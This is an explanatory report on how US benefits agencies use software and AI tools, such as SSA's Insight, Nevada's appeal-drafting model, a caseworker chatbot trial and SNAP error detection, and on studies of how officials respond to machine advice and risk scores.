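SSA receives about 2.2 million disability claims a year, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025). State agencies make the first decision under federal rules. A claimant who is refused can ask the state agency to reconsider, and then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who looks at the case afresh. The Appeals Council, the last stage inside the agency, can let the judge's decision stand, change it or send it back (a remand). After that, the claimant can go to federal court.

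Officials work through up to five questions in a fixed order. The questions appear in an appendix to *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), an audit by the agency's Office of the Inspector General.

1. Is the claimant doing substantial paid work? If so, the claim fails.
2. Does the claimant have a severe impairment that will last at least 12 months or end in death? If not, the claim fails.
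3. Is it as serious as one of the roughly 200 impairments listed in the rules? If so, the claimant is disabled.
4. Can the claimant still do their previous work? If so, the claim fails.
5. Can the claimant do any other work, given their age, education and experience? If not, the claimant is disabled.

The last two answers depend on "residual functional capacity", the most a person can still do despite the impairment. An official has to infer this from medical records and the claimant's reports of symptoms such as pain, and two judges can read the same file differently. The Academy's task force writes that judges' grant rates have varied from 10 to 90 percent, although SSA has made them more consistent. Chronicle Legal, a commercial site that compiles SSA's data, still lists rates from 8.6 to 98.2 percent for the year to July 2026. SSA does not adjust its published figures, such as those in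 *ALJ Disposition Data FY 2025*, for how much time each judge spends on cases, so the extremes may come from judges who decided very few.

Glaze and colleagues attribute the variation to poor training, loosely written policy, the lack of a clear quality standard, and shortcuts officials develop under time pressure. Managers could not order judges to agree, because federal personnel law limits how far SSA can review a judge's decisions. They could give judges better information about their errors, but first they had to identify them.

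### From electronic files to a definition of error

In the 1990s and 2000s SSA installed electronic case management systems and began storing evidence in digital folders. The systems and folders showed where a case was, but not what had gone wrong in it. Analysts at the Appeals Council still described the faults in judges' decisions in free text, on a wide variety of forms.

In the mid-2000s, members of the Appeals Council mapped the agency's policy as a decision tree with about 2,000 possible types of decision. They used the tree to build the Appeals Council Analysis Tool, an electronic form that took analysts through set questions and stored the answers as data. The Council also defined a good decision as one that was factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and compliant with policy. The hearing offices required only that a decision be "legally sufficient". With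 a common form and a narrower definition, analysts who found the same fault were more likely to record it in the same way.

The Office of Appellate Operations, which consists of the Council and its staff, could then make colour-coded tables showing how often courts and hearing offices produced each kind of error or remand. Managers used the tables to choose which problems to examine in "focused reviews" of how individual judges had weighed evidence and applied policy, and to decide what to put in online training materials for judges. Reviewers found that nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Judges had skipped steps that usually made no difference but occasionally did.

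Some errors came from unclear rules, so staff proposed rewording the rules and made hundreds of changes to the manual for hearings and appeals. This work later helped the programmers, since software can check a step only if the policy states it precisely. Glaze and colleagues think it also helped users accept Insight, because staff who already read a rule the same way were more likely to agree with an alert about it. They say that agencies can run many pilots while such work is still under way.

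### Working around the agency's own rules

The Office of Appellate Operations did much of this without a budget for it. The agency turned down the office's early requests for staff, so managers stopped asking and did not publicise the work, which Glaze and colleagues call "stealth innovation". Managers first set numerical targets for 12 kinds of task and cut the time trainees needed to become fully productive from 18 months to five. Output rose from 94 cases per staff member in the 2009 financial year to 161 in 2017. Managers eventually moved about 6 percent of staff to exploratory data projects. Higher targets could have encouraged the shortcuts the office was trying to correct, and the output figures would not show it.

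Personnel rules were another obstacle. The office could hire only attorneys, so managers looked for ones who also knew statistics or computer science. Job descriptions and union agreements limited how long employees could work outside their normal duties. Managers wrote some broader job descriptions and agreed with union representatives that employees on temporary assignments could stay longer if they kept doing some ordinary casework.

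Budget and contracting rules tend to treat software as a one-off purchase, which a large team builds and a small one maintains. To get substantial funding, staff also had to present a well-researched business case to an investment board, which is hard to do for an untested idea. Glaze, who knew both disability law and programming, proposed Insight to the office's leaders in 2015, and they let him develop it outside his regular legal duties. SSA later spent millions turning the prototype into a system for thousands of users. Staff who did well at combining legal and technical work still had no clear route to promotion.

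Independence probably had a drawback too. In 2019 SSA OIG found that the developers had not consulted the Office of Retirement and Disability Policy, which leads on disability policy, about whether Insight's alerts reflected that policy correctly.

The office also tried tools that changed only the order of work. One grouped similar cases so that an official could deal with them together. Another estimated which claims were likely to succeed and moved them forward in the queue. The office never showed these estimates to the staff deciding the claims, to avoid prejudicing them. That was sensible, since the model picked out 10 percent of cases as likely awards when only about 3 percent normally succeeded in full. The Social Security Administration (2024) describes a similar model used at the initial stage, Quick Disability Determinations, which finds applications that are very likely to succeed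 and have medical evidence readily available.

### One draft decision on the screen

At a hearing office, the judge gives instructions to a decision writer, who drafts the decision and returns it. In a hypothetical case, a 51-year-old warehouse worker with a back injury says she has been unable to work since she was 49. The judge finds that she can do only desk work and tells the writer to draft a denial. For the fifth question, the writer cites a rule for people under 50.

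When the writer clicks on Insight, the program extracts the findings from the draft and combines them with data from the case system. The writer then sees several things:

- a summary with her date of birth, the date she filed and her age at the start and end of the period in question
- an alert that the cited rule may not fit her age
- perhaps another alert, that the draft calls her depression severe but places no mental limits on the work she can do
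- links to the relevant policies.

Insight checks for about 30 kinds of problem, but it does not recommend how to fix them or how to decide the case. An on-screen reminder tells staff to treat an alert only as a starting point for their own analysis. The writer can correct the draft, raise the question with the judge or, if the alert is wrong, leave the text alone.

The alert would matter here because the rules are more generous from age 50. The judge might decide that the woman became disabled on her fiftieth birthday, making the decision partially favourable. As of November 2018, the agency was not using Insight on such decisions.

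Insight also analyzes the draft decision, not the medical file, so it gives no alert if the judge misunderstood a scan but the draft is consistent. A strict judge and a lenient one could write opposite decisions on the same evidence, and both decisions could pass every check. The program could therefore remove many mistakes without much changing the gap in grant rates.

### Training, required use and measured effects

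Appeals staff tested Insight first, in a voluntary pilot that began in January 2017. In the pilot, 46 analysts, 83 percent of those with access, used it on 660 decisions. Most survey respondents found the alerts accurate and useful, and in August SSA offered the program to all appeals analysts and adjudicators. Hearing offices at five sites began using it that September. Decision writers across the country received training in August and September 2018, and their managers required them to run Insight on every fully favourable draft. Mistakes in fully favourable decisions could easily have gone unnoticed, because claimants have little reason to appeal a full award and SSA had checked only 1.6 percent of favourable decisions before payment in 2014 and 2015.

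The best-known results come from the appeals office's study of about 50,000 cases in the first five months after all its analysts had access to the software.

| Measure | Analysts who used Insight | Analysts who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Errors recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases an adjudicator returned for more work | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Average processing time | 4.7 days shorter | (comparison group) |

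Analysts chose whether to use Insight, and used it 55 to 60 percent of the time. More careful analysts may have used it more often, and analysts in general may have used it on simpler cases, particularly since it did not cover every kind of decision. The figures are therefore consistent with a real benefit, but can't show how much of the difference Insight caused. In a separate study of two alerts, the office found that they were correct more than 86 percent of the time, so up to about one in seven was a false alarm.

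There is much less evidence from hearing offices. SSA counted 6,636 uses of Insight between April and August 2018, but did not compare drafts written with and without it. The agency's plan had said that better drafts would reduce remands. In February 2019, SSA told the auditors that Insight could not guarantee this because remands have many causes.

The auditors ran their own survey of 633 employees and received 302 replies, 258 of them from people who had received training. Among the 274 who had used the program, 80 percent thought its alerts were accurate and 74 percent found them useful. At the appeals office, 75 of 204 users said Insight made them faster and 15 said slower, while in hearing offices 7 of 70 said faster and 16 said slower. One user explained that most alerts arrived after a draft was complete, so acting on them meant rewriting part of it. The agency had made the program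 compulsory for hearing office staff, the group less likely to save time with it. Writers had a reason to dismiss valid alerts unless managers allowed extra time for each draft.

Staff could also report bad alerts through the program, but the agency described the response as "fairly minimal". By 2019 SSA had spent more than $3.4 million on Insight and had not estimated the cost of maintaining it. SSA agreed to the auditors' recommendations to measure whether Insight was meeting its goals, consider making it compulsory for appeals analysts, and have the policy office review the alerts.

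### When the form limits the reasoning

State examiners, who make the first decision, have less choice about using their software than decision writers have about using Insight. They must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), which takes them through the five questions on a series of screens and produces the official explanation of the decision. The standard form gives the agency data it can use for training and feedback, much as the Appeals Council's form did.

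Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that eCAT also affects how examiners reason. In one update, SSA changed eCAT so that examiners could no longer inadvertently use a particular medical-vocational rule to settle a claim, though the regulation stayed the same. The change may well have prevented mistakes, but Talbert worries that software can remove a line of reasoning that the law permits. A judge who later reads the explanation would see no sign that it was missing. Examiners can't choose an option that eCAT doesn't offer, whereas decision writers can disregard Insight's alert about a rule.

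### Fewer staff and newer tools

In April 2025 the National Academy of Social Insurance's task force reported that hearing and appeals staff were still using Insight. It attributed the backlog of claims to understaffing and high turnover. The Academy's statement about the report, *National Academy Task Force on AI, Emerging Tech & Disability Benefits*, includes a member's warning that SSA should not cut staff on the assumption that AI would fill the gap. Some task force members came from public employees' unions, which have an interest in staffing. Even so, by August 2026 SSA had lost nearly 8,000 more employees than it had hired since January 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000*.

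The effect on claimants is mixed. First decisions took 185 days on average, 24 fewer than a year earlier, but the number of people waiting for a hearing rose from about 281,000 to 358,000. In the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*, the agency's head, Frank Bisignano, credited the faster decisions to technology, cooperation with the states and a focus on efficiency. These figures don't isolate the effect of any tool. But if hearing offices have more cases per judge and writer, both will have less time to investigate alerts, and managers will find it harder to spare experienced lawyers for the kind of groundwork that made Insight possible.

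SSA has also been extending software to medical records with IMAGEN, a program that finds and organises key evidence in claimants' files, which can exceed 1,000 pages. Some state examiners use it. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes a $1.98 million investment in IMAGEN and a new case system, begun in October 2024. One aim is to flag possible problems in the reasons examiners give, which would bring checks like Insight's to the first stage. The fund lists faster and more accurate decisions as expected benefits.

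Robles (2026), in *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims*, reports that a data-sharing network can now give SSA complete, structured medical records within minutes. Software could in principle provide stronger checks by comparing a judge's findings with such records, which Insight could not do. SSA also told the task force that it might use generative AI to help write decisions. Officials would then start from the program's draft, whereas Insight checks drafts that officials have written.

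The agency still has trouble showing whether its changes work. SSA OIG's *Contract with Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory* (2025) covers outside advice SSA bought on its disability process. SSA OIG recommended that the agency measure whether the advice it had adopted was improving efficiency and accuracy, and listed the recommendation as open. It had recommended much the same for Insight six years earlier. In its *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026), issued in August, the Social Security Administration asked outsiders how to recruit AI specialists, train staff to use the tools and oversee them.

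In October 2026 SSA also began replacing the full written decision in some fully favourable cases with a short notice. El Cronista reports that the detailed reasoning goes into a separate worksheet in the electronic case folder. Writers had to run Insight on fully favourable drafts, and the program depends on findings appearing in a predictable order. If SSA wants software to keep checking these decisions, the worksheet will have to preserve that order or the developers will have to adapt the program.

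## Language-model tools for benefits caseworkers in the United States

Nevada has bought software that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals for officials to check. It uses a large language model, a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and can write fluent prose. Caseworkers in Los Angeles have tried a chatbot built on the same technology to answer questions about benefit rules. The Social Security Administration uses software called Insight to check draft rulings that officials have written, and several states use AI to look for mistakes in food assistance cases.

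Checking a draft ruling takes more work than weighing a score. Suppose a cashier quits when her employer moves her to night shifts, and a draft ruling denies her benefits on the ground that she left without good cause. An official has to confirm that the draft reports her testimony correctly, that the law it cites exists and applies, and that the conclusion follows. The draft may also leave something out, such as a letter in which the employer promised her day shifts. An omission is especially hard to find because the draft can read well without the letter, and only someone who knows the file will notice that it is missing.

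### Nevada's draft rulings

When someone in Nevada appeals an unemployment benefits decision, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and issues a written decision within 30 days. Appeals piled up during the pandemic. The Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) began working with Google in September 2023, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), and state officials approved a contract in August 2024. TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide if people should receive* reported a payment to Google of $1,383,838. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* later gave a total price of $2.6 million, of which the state had spent about $1.1 million by early 2026.

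Hearings take place over Zoom. The program receives the transcript and the documents, searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, and uses what it finds to write a recommended decision. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* calls this method retrieval-augmented generation. The referee checks the findings and the cited law before signing the ruling.

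In 2024, *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (Fordham IPLJ) reported that the tool was expected to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. But the five minutes cover only the program's work. DETR later said that human review could add 10 to 30 minutes, and that a ruling without the tool took from 10 minutes to several hours. The tool could therefore save more than two hours on a three-hour case but lengthen a ten-minute one.

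Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services doubted even the larger saving, which she said "only happens if the review is very cursory" (Okemwa, *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals*). She may be too pessimistic about referees who have just held the hearing, since they know the case and can check a draft faster than someone new to it. A referee who opens the draft three weeks and many hearings later will depend much more on the program's summary.

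The contract required state workers to judge 90 percent of the tool's decisions correct. DETR tested the tool on old appeals and found that it sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents. Its director, Christopher Sewell, said the agency had fixed both faults, but that teaching the program to rule accurately was "taking a lot longer than we thought". He also wanted accuracy somewhat above 90 percent.

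If the tool only met the contract's minimum accuracy, ten of every 100 appeals would get a wrong draft, and those claimants would depend on the referees to catch the mistakes. DETR's tests measured the quality of the drafts but not how many wrong drafts a referee would catch at normal working speed. The agency could find out by giving referees a set of old appeals, some with drafts it knows to be faulty, and counting the faults they correct.

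*Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, reports that the department's tool for drafting appeal rulings cut the time to a decision by up to 75 percent. Months later the department was still testing the tool on old appeals, so the figure can hardly describe live rulings. The department promises that referees will keep complete authority over decisions, but the entry describes no training in checking drafts and no time set aside for it. The department also recommends using the tool to introduce new staff to the work. Referees who learn the law from the tool's drafts may find it harder to see when a draft is wrong. In Allegheny County, less experienced screeners likewise followed the county's risk score more closely than senior ones did.

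The state workers' union said AI should never replace public employees' judgment and experience. State Senator Skip Daly expected referees to get used to the tool and then comfortable with it, which is how automation bias might develop. State Senator Dina Neal objected that the state had not asked claimants for their consent. TechSpot also reports a concern that courts may be unable to overturn a ruling based on the program's mistake, which could make the referee's review a claimant's last real chance of a correction.

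DETR had rolled out the tool by the spring of 2026, when The Nevada Independent published the opinion column *Wrong answers, faster*. According to the column, claimants cannot opt out and may not know that a program drafted their ruling. DETR does not appear to have published figures since then on how often referees change the drafts or how long they spend on them.

### A chatbot trial with 125 caseworkers

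A randomised experiment in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how people respond to wrong answers from a language model. It involved 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits but do not decide applications. They cover a dozen or more programmes, so they know each one less well than a government eligibility worker knows food assistance.

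The researchers wrote 770 multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance rules, based on mistakes that government staff commonly make, and two experts verified each answer. One question concerns a client who wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Only clients who are elderly or have a legally recognised disability may do so. A caseworker who doesn't know this has no reason to doubt a wrong answer.

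Each participant answered 45 questions between May and July 2025. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a suggested answer to each. The researchers prepared these answers in advance, instead of using a live chatbot, so that they could control how often the suggestions were right. The suggestions might be right 53 percent of the time for one participant and every time for another.

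The control group answered 49 percent of the questions correctly and the others 70.4 percent, a gain of 21 percentage points. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, a report by the chatbot's developer, Nava, and its research partners (Chen, Esposito and colleagues), gives the improvement as about 40 percent, as does a trade article, ExecutiveBiz's *Nava Labs Releases Open-Source AI Toolkit to Support Public Benefits Caseworkers*. The 40 percent figure is probably a relative gain, since 21 points is a little over 40 percent of 49.

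More than half of the caseworkers who saw suggestions were given a set that was right at least 96 percent of the time, which raised the average. Caseworkers whose suggestions were right 80 to 93 percent of the time scored 73.2 percent, and those whose suggestions were right 53 to 73 percent of the time scored 57.1 percent. Nava's real chatbot answered 76 to 82 percent of the questions in the assessments correctly, so caseworkers using it would probably score between these two groups.

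To measure the effect of wrong suggestions, the researchers looked at the 35 questions that at least some participants had seen with one.

| Difficulty | Correct with no suggestion | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

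These figures give a rough estimate of how often a chatbot must be right to help caseworkers. On easy questions, a right suggestion raised accuracy by about 10 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 45, so the chatbot would have to be right about 81 percent of the time to avoid lowering accuracy overall. On hard questions, it would need to be right only about 17 percent of the time, because caseworkers' accuracy was already low and wrong suggestions could not reduce it much. The estimate for easy questions is based on only four questions. Even so, an agency has some reason to offer a chatbot for unusual questions and let experienced staff answer familiar ones themselves.

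Participants could not tell the chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. Participants said they followed its suggestions about 70 percent of the time, and their agreement did not vary significantly with the quality of the suggestions, so they also rejected many correct ones. Even when every suggestion was correct, they answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau" and suspect a lack of trust. A general warning that chatbots make mistakes could worsen this underreliance, because people might then reject more correct suggestions.

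The suggestions did not save time either. The typical answer took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without. The researchers asked participants not to use search engines or other tools, so the trial can't show how well caseworkers would do if they had time to look up a rule.

### Citations and support from managers

Gosciak and colleagues suggest that chatbots should quote policy word for word so that caseworkers can check it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of 46 physicians, suggests that citations can also lead people to accept wrong answers. The physicians answered medical questions first alone and then with a language model's advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When they were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34 percent of the time without a supporting citation and 77 percent of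 the time with one. But when they were right and the model was wrong, the share who kept their own answer fell from 92 percent without a citation to 35 percent with one.

The physicians judged whether a source supported the answer, and some may have read the source generously because the answer had already convinced them. The citation may therefore have caused only part of the difference. A citation to a real law makes checking easier for a Nevada referee, but he still has to read the law and decide whether it covers the cashier's case.

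Nava's real chatbot cites its sources. In a 14-week pilot, 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County could use it in their ordinary work. About 65 percent did, asking an average of 14 questions each, or one a week. Use declined over time. The heaviest users worked at sites where staff took an active part in training, managers kept encouraging use and colleagues helped one another. Chen and colleagues read this as a sign that such support matters, but keen caseworkers may both attend more training and use the chatbot more.

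Nava PBC, the chatbot's developer, found that some caseworkers skipped it because they thought they already knew the answer. Other reasons for using it less or not at all include a preference for official websites and a fear that the chatbot's rules were out of date, which made some caseworkers want to see when each answer was last updated. The trial's results on easy questions suggest that some of this caution was sensible.

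### Food assistance errors and the new penalties

In November 2026 the news site Proof News reported that states were turning to AI to find mistakes in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food. Blake summarises the report in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. The federal government has always paid for the benefits, while states decide who receives them and how much each household gets. A 2025 law will make states with many payment errors pay part of the cost.

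State auditors recheck a random sample of cases each month to produce the payment error rate, which is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by all benefits paid. Suppose one family receives $300 and should have received $200, while another receives $200 and should have received $300. The state has spent the right total, but the errors add up to $200, which is 40 percent of the $500 paid.

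From October 2027, a state with a SNAP error rate of 6 percent or more must pay at least 5 percent of the cost of its SNAP benefits, rising to 15 percent if its rate is above 10 percent. For the first year, a state can choose to be charged on its 2025 or 2026 rate (OPB, *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon*, 2026). Congress delayed the charge by up to two years for states with especially high rates (CBPP, *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*). The national rate for 2025 was 10.62 percent, and only nine states were below 6 percent (Reason, *States Will Soon Face Huge Penalties for Their Food Stamp Mistakes*, 2026). Nevada's rate was about 6.5 percent, and the state will owe roughly $50 million a year unless it lowers that by half a point (The Nevada Independent, *Nevada will pay $19M more for SNAP this year*).

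The main rate does not count eligible people whom a state wrongly refuses. Approving a doubtful application may therefore add to the state's bill, while wrongly rejecting one does not. According to FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, Congress ended bonuses for good administration in 2018, so states no longer gain from keeping wrongful denials low. An AI warning that a family's income looks too low will therefore reach a caseworker whose agency has much more to lose from wrongly paying benefits than from wrongly denying them.

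Michigan's tool, MiCARA, combines AI with fixed rules to check cases before approval. An official told state senators in March 2026 that it had read 17,500 cases in three months. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the tool had caught more than $150,000 in potential errors in about 1,500 of those cases, or about $100 per case. The state says an eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision. It has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case, and the ACLU of Michigan has requested records to find out how well the tool works.

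Nevada has spent about $1 million on a program from the software company SAS that gives likely errors a risk score, so that caseworkers can check the riskiest cases first. SAS said the program helped caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments in the first two months, and the state said nobody had wrongly lost or waited for benefits as a result. West Virginia has paid nearly $900,000 for the same program, and Florida's legislators have approved $4 million for a similar purpose.

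Public accounts of these tools do not mention money to teach caseworkers how to judge the tools' warnings. A survey quoted by Reason found that states were expanding training in general. Nevada's caseworkers received hours of extra training, but it covered new work requirements that the state had about 30 days to introduce. The head of the state's social services division had said it might leave posts vacant to save money, so caseworkers there may have to check more warnings with fewer colleagues.

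### How much a good flag could save

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used past audit data to simulate two ways of choosing what to recheck. A risk score shows an experienced reviewer which cases probably contain a mistake, but not where to look. A language model could instead compare a pay slip with the wage the caseworker entered and flag the difference. It could not find income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because the file would contain no record of it.

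In the simulation, a reviewer needs ten minutes to check one part of a case, such as earned income, and has a 50 percent chance of correcting any mistakes there. Checking a flag takes five minutes. Four out of five flags are right, and the reviewer corrects 80 percent of the real errors. On these assumptions, risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as risk scores combined with flags, and the combination still cost less when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions widely.

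No state has confirmed these numbers in practice. A reviewer would spend about eight minutes per corrected error if four in five flags are right, and about 31 minutes if only one in five is. Michigan could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its rate of false flags. The assumption that reviewers dismiss false flags also needs testing, since the caseworkers in Los Angeles often accepted wrong suggestions. A reviewer who accepts a false flag could turn a correct payment into a wrong one.

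### The case for taking people out of some steps

In May 2026 Ankur Saini, technology chief for several units of the US Department of Transportation, argued that people would have to be removed entirely from some steps of the work. Otherwise, he said, "your human will always be your limiting factor" (FedScoop, *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*). One of his units oversees about seven million drivers and handles about 500,000 inspections a year, but believes that many fraudulent carriers escape these inspections. Saini wanted AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks on their own, to request documents from a carrier without waiting for an official.

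He is right about the arithmetic. If every Nevada draft needs a 30-minute review, a referee can finish at most 16 in an eight-hour day, however fast the program writes. Automation can also save a lot of time on some tasks. *AI can help government work better*, an opinion article in FedScoop by the head of the research firm Mathematica, describes a pilot in King County, Washington, that removes personal information from tax exemption applications. Officials there estimate that it cut the time per application from 30 minutes to less than five seconds.

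Officials at other agencies were more cautious. Melody Bell of the Department of Energy said her office would never remove people from the process, and Tiffany Swygert of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services said the agency's work was too complex for AI to replace people. Officials from Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the FBI were hesitant about AI agents in general.

Saini proposed less than these replies suggest. He spoke of handing over "benign decisions" and accepted that a federal agency must be able to explain its decisions. Federal rules on high-impact AI also set limits. But it is hard to know which decisions are benign. A trucking company can usually answer an unnecessary request for documents with little trouble, while a family on food assistance may lose its benefits if it misses the deadline for a similar request. An agency would therefore need to consider the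 consequences of each step before automating it.

Keeping people in every step can also harm applicants, because those who cannot reach an official may lose benefits. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) models four food assistance call centres, using data from a lawsuit in Missouri. The state had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff to bring waits below two minutes. According to the model, the state could achieve this without new staff if it cut the time per call by 75 percent, or with 50 new staff if it cut it by half. AI might shorten calls but could not replace the interviews entirely, because personnel rules restrict who may do the work.

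Missouri could also reduce the number of interviews by having households reapply every year instead of every six months. In the model, this would bring waits below two minutes with no new staff, though it might require a change in federal policy. Nevada, by contrast, now reviews each household's eligibility twice a year instead of once, to lower its error rate before the penalties begin.

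## Studies of how officials treat machine advice

In field studies, child welfare workers rarely follow a computer's score automatically. They tend to accept a score that matches their own judgment and explain away one that doesn't. The caseworkers in the Los Angeles chatbot trial often adopted wrong answers, but they were answering questions about rules they only partly knew, whereas a child welfare team has just read the family's file. Rejecting a score helps families only if the workers have good reasons for it, and experiments suggest that stereotypes can affect whose advice people follow and when.

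### Advice that fits a stereotype

Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype and to give it less weight when it doesn't. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat, in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, say they found this tendency in an earlier survey experiment with Dutch participants. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance along with evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

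Participants followed the algorithm's advice no more than the expert's, so the researchers concluded that they had found no evidence of automation bias. This comparison tests whether people trust an algorithm more than they trust a human expert. It can't show whether they trust both too much, so officials may still accept advice they should doubt.

A second experiment repeated the comparison and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

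When the researchers repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and the researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness might weaken as memories of the scandal fade.

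Selective adherence would not show up in an ordinary override log. Suppose a program predicts poor performance for 20 teachers, all of whom have good reports from classroom visits. Ten belong to a minority. A manager overrides the prediction for eight of the ten majority teachers and two of the ten minority teachers. Her override rate of 50 percent looks like a sign of independent judgment, and each decision may seem reasonable by itself. The agency would see the problem only if it compared override rates between groups with similar predictions and evidence.

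### What caseworkers said when they saw the score

Most of the field evidence comes from studies of child welfare scores like Allegheny County's, which run from 1 to 20 and predict whether a child will be removed from home. The scores draw on past records and leave out the current allegation, which a team of caseworkers reads and discusses before deciding whether to investigate.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 such meetings, videotaped in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced its tool. The meetings covered 207 reports, which took about 12 minutes each on average. The county randomly gave some teams access to the score and told them to form an initial view before opening it.

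The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, its members reconsidered because they could not rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team had closed a report of sexual abuse because colleagues were already reviewing an earlier report about the child. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted those colleagues and proposed combining the two reports. The researchers found no significant relation between the score and the decision to investigate, although the sample may have been too small to detect a modest one.

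Nobody in the transcripts questioned a score that matched the team's view. Scores in the middle of the range frustrated people, who had to choose between investigating and closing the report. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted the team's view, team members usually looked for faults in the tool instead of reconsidering the case.

Some of the caseworkers' explanations were sound. When one team decided to investigate because a mother had injured her child in a fight, a caseworker correctly pointed out that the tool could not account for an injury in the current report. But caseworkers were guessing when they attributed high scores to parents' drinking, because they did not know how much weight the tool gave it. Some also assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, although the tool did not use them. All the caseworkers had received three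 hours of mandatory training, but some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know which records the tool used.

One team closed a report about possible neglect despite a score of 19. A caseworker said that the boy "gets soap to wash himself, even if it's small pieces". She may have been right that the allegation did not meet the legal standard, but her remark was not about the history behind the score. The study did not follow families afterwards, so it can't show which of these decisions were mistakes. The cameras may also have affected what people said.

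The recordings came from a larger trial reported in Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman's *Algorithms and Decision-Making* (2025). According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, possibly because they feared missing a child in danger. Discussion time also fell slightly in the trial.

The trial's design made effects on children hard to measure. The county randomised teams by day, so a family whose first report went to a team without the score might have its next report go to a team with it. If half the teams had the score, a family with three reports would have an 87.5 percent chance of encountering it at least once, leaving few such families for an unexposed comparison group. The pandemic also disrupted the trial.

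### A trial that measured children's injuries

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided this problem by randomising families. Their trial ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. When a family first entered the trial, the software either showed the team its score or hid it, and the family kept that status if someone reported it again. About 170 workers served on the teams at some point. The teams recorded scores in 73 percent of the cases in which they could see them, and may have looked at scores in other cases without recording them.

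Children in families with a visible score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower in this group. Children whom the county placed in foster care scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children. The 0.05 reduction is about 11 percent of that gap, which is large for a tool that only provides a number for use in a meeting.

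The county investigated about the same share of families in both groups, and it did not investigate more of the high-scoring ones when teams could see the score. The improvement seems to have come from choosing different families. Meeting notes suggest that the score led teams to talk more about family structure and recent changes. For instance, if the score summarises a mother's long record, a team can spend its time asking about the partner who has just moved in. The gains were concentrated in more complex reports, including those that workers said they were unsure about.

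This is hard to reconcile with the Douglas County transcripts, where a score rarely changed anyone's mind. The order of the meeting may explain part of the difference. Douglas County's teams formed a view before opening the score, while teams in the larger county heard the allegation, saw the score and then deliberated. An early score can direct the discussion, but it may also make people less willing to reach a different conclusion. Nobody has randomised the order in these meetings, though an agency could do so cheaply.

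In both counties the screen also showed the estimated chance of removal, but staff discussed only the score. In the larger county, a score of 15 meant a 14 percent chance and a score of 20 meant 48 percent. Someone who read 15 out of 20 as a 75 percent chance would overstate the risk more than fivefold. Grimon and Mills say the workers knew that risk did not rise evenly with the score, but workers could know this and still not remember the percentage during a meeting. Training could have staff practise converting scores to percentages.

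The evidence for fewer injuries is good but not conclusive. The result for the combined index was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. Several of the separate measures were significant only among children reported in the trial's first year, whom the researchers could follow for longer. Differences in harm between ethnic and income groups also seemed to narrow, but the sample was too small to confirm this.

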